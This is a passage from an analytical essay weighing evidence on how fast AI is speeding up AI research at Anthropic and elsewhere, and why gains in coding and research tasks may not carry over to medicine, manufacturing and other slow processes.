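However, the estimate depends heavily on which analysis and which models are used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that earlier scores understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would exaggerate their recent progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

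Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions, which Anthropic had the right to make to remove confidential information. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a statement that many of the conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which he also defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

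Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two further limits that METR acknowledges. Progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's result is therefore mostly evidence about narrow capabilities, and it would look much the same whether or not the models were becoming more useful in hospitals and factories.

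METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, though it changed its mind several times and is not confident. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. Thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

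I would not put much weight on that extrapolation. METR compared only two periods, so it measured a single increase in pace, which doesn't show how quickly the pace will keep rising. The acceleration may also not be self-sustaining, since Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI contributes too little to research for that. Better measurements may be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant abilities of publicly available models were becoming harder to measure.

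### Evidence from outside Anthropic

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A system that needs that much help can still be useful, but a company could run only as many copies as its researchers had time to supervise.

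Ramez Naam, the software engineer whose Intel example Vinding used, objected the same month in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on real research tasks. If he is right, the rapid gains on general tests have not carried over to the work that matters most for the loop. His claim is compatible with METR's finding, because models could improve twice as fast on well-specified tasks while not improving on less well-specified ones.

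Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

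Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have judged other answers to their own questions too strictly. But the experiment shows why measuring the share of work that AI does can mislead. Both projects would have counted as almost fully automated on an index of engineering hours, yet neither produced research the experts would accept.

### More code than finished software

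Other industries should benefit first in software development, because it resembles the work AI companies have automated. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Joel Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that AI made engineers less productive. By early 2026, the technical workers Becker surveyed reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. These are again self-reports, but the change suggests that the earlier result is out of date.

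A July 2026 study by He and colleagues found that developers at one firm produced 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. A pull request is closer to a finished product than a line of code is, but someone still has to review it, combine it with other people's changes and decide whether customers want it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of new software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If coding had become 2.8 times as fast and everything else had stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a 30% gain overall when coding made up about 36% of the work. This is only a rough guide because 180% is the top of a range, but the gap between coding and releases could arise without anything unusual about software companies.

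The lack of extra downloads is a separate problem, because releasing more software doesn't give people more time to use it or more needs for it to meet. Anthropic reports that programmers saved about a billion changes in 2025 on GitHub, the site that stores most of the world's software. By mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. It is implausible that software became fourteen times as useful in that time.

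Evidence from firms in general is weaker still. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their profits, the same as a year earlier, although the share of large firms using AI agents on a substantial scale had risen from 27% to 40% over that year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

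Profit is a poor measure of productivity, though. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs, competition may force them all to lower their prices, so customers gain and profits stay the same. A survey of the past three years also mostly covers models much weaker than those of late 2026. The two surveys are good evidence that AI had not yet transformed most businesses, but they are little guide to what current models could do for them.

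### What makes a process hard to speed up

The tasks that have improved quickly differ from the rest most clearly in how easily their results can be checked. Claude could time its training program after every change, so it could try many changes and keep the best. A company can't run a thousand versions of a five-year strategy and compare them, so it has to rely on judgement. An AI whose judgement is no better than the managers' may produce more plans but not better ones.

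Checking also matters because errors add up over a long process. Anthropic's Economic Index reports that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a process has 20 steps and AI does each one correctly 95% of the time. If nobody checks the steps, the process succeeds only 36% of the time. A quick test after each step would let the AI correct most of its errors and make the process reliable. If only an expert can spot an error, the expert's time limits how fast the process can go.

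Physical steps are hard to speed up for a different reason. An AI can design a better pump in an afternoon, but someone still has to buy the metal, build the pump and install it. Robots could eventually do this work faster, and Anthropic expects progress in robotics to follow progress in AI research fairly quickly. But robots would still have to wait for concrete to set and crops to grow.

Many processes also include waiting times that no amount of work can shorten. For example, doctors have to wait decades to see what a drug does to people over that time. Suppose a new drug takes three years to find, eight to test on patients and one to get approved. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 9.3, so the whole process is only 1.3 times as fast.

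AI can still improve the results of a slow process. If AI picks better drug candidates, so that two in ten pass their trials instead of one, the same number of trials produces twice as many drugs, though each takes as long as before. A firm could also test many drugs at once if it can find enough patients. Waiting times limit how soon the first improvement arrives more than how many eventually arrive. This distinction matters for a feedback loop because each round has to wait for the result of the last.

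Tacit knowledge is what people know how to do but have never written down. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks worse before any instrument shows it, and a machinist may hear that a tool is wearing out. Because models learn mostly from recorded material, they have little chance to learn these skills. Cameras and sensors could record some of them, and an AI trained on recordings of thousands of nurses might learn to notice the same signs. But collecting the recordings would take time, and many patients would object.

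Finally, some processes are slow because other people have a right to be involved. A patient has to agree to a trial, and a court has to hear both sides. Anthropic gives the example of elections, which AI can't make happen sooner than a constitution allows. A country can change its laws, but that also requires agreement. The need for consent can slow AI research too. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

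A process can include both easy and hard steps. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. An AI can often confirm a flaw by showing that an attack works. But engineers have to repair each flaw without breaking anything else, and the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to fixing them.

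Premise 5 is therefore more plausible as a claim about method than about speed. The five steps that improved the hospital's literature reviews (record, find waste, change, measure, keep what helps) could improve almost any organisation. But they might make the reviews ten times as fast and patient treatment only slightly faster. An intelligence explosion in AI research would not necessarily accelerate medicine or manufacturing as much, even if AI understood both fields perfectly.

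### Slow adoption

Those who believe AI will speed up most work can reply that these results measure adoption rather than ability. Firms have to buy the tools, train their staff, connect old computer systems and reorganise the work around what AI does well. Anthropic says that current models have only begun to spread through the economy, and expects major changes even if the models never improve again. It thinks a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000.

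The reply explains some of the gap. A firm that releases software four times a year won't release it more often after giving its programmers AI unless it changes its schedule, which it could do once it trusts the new way of working. Economic surveys will also always lag behind the newest models, and they lag further when models improve quickly.

However, slow adoption does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the firms that use AI most would then already have much faster processes. Anthropic can use its own models before anyone else, has strong reasons to reorganise around them and runs about 30,000 agents at a time on its main internal platform. Yet METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before, on the kind of task where AI helps most. That is a large gain for a whole research process in about a year, but far less than the gains on individual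 tasks.

The gain may grow as Anthropic removes its own bottlenecks, for example by automating more code review. The company thinks spotting and fixing such bottlenecks may become the most important skill for any organisation. An AI system that was good at recursive task optimisation would have this skill, and could also help other firms adopt AI faster. It could redesign a hospital's schedules or identify unnecessary approvals.

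Steps that are slow for good reasons would be a bigger obstacle than slow adoption. If a hospital takes three years to adopt AI, the delay ends once it has done so. A trial that has to follow patients for five years will still take five years.
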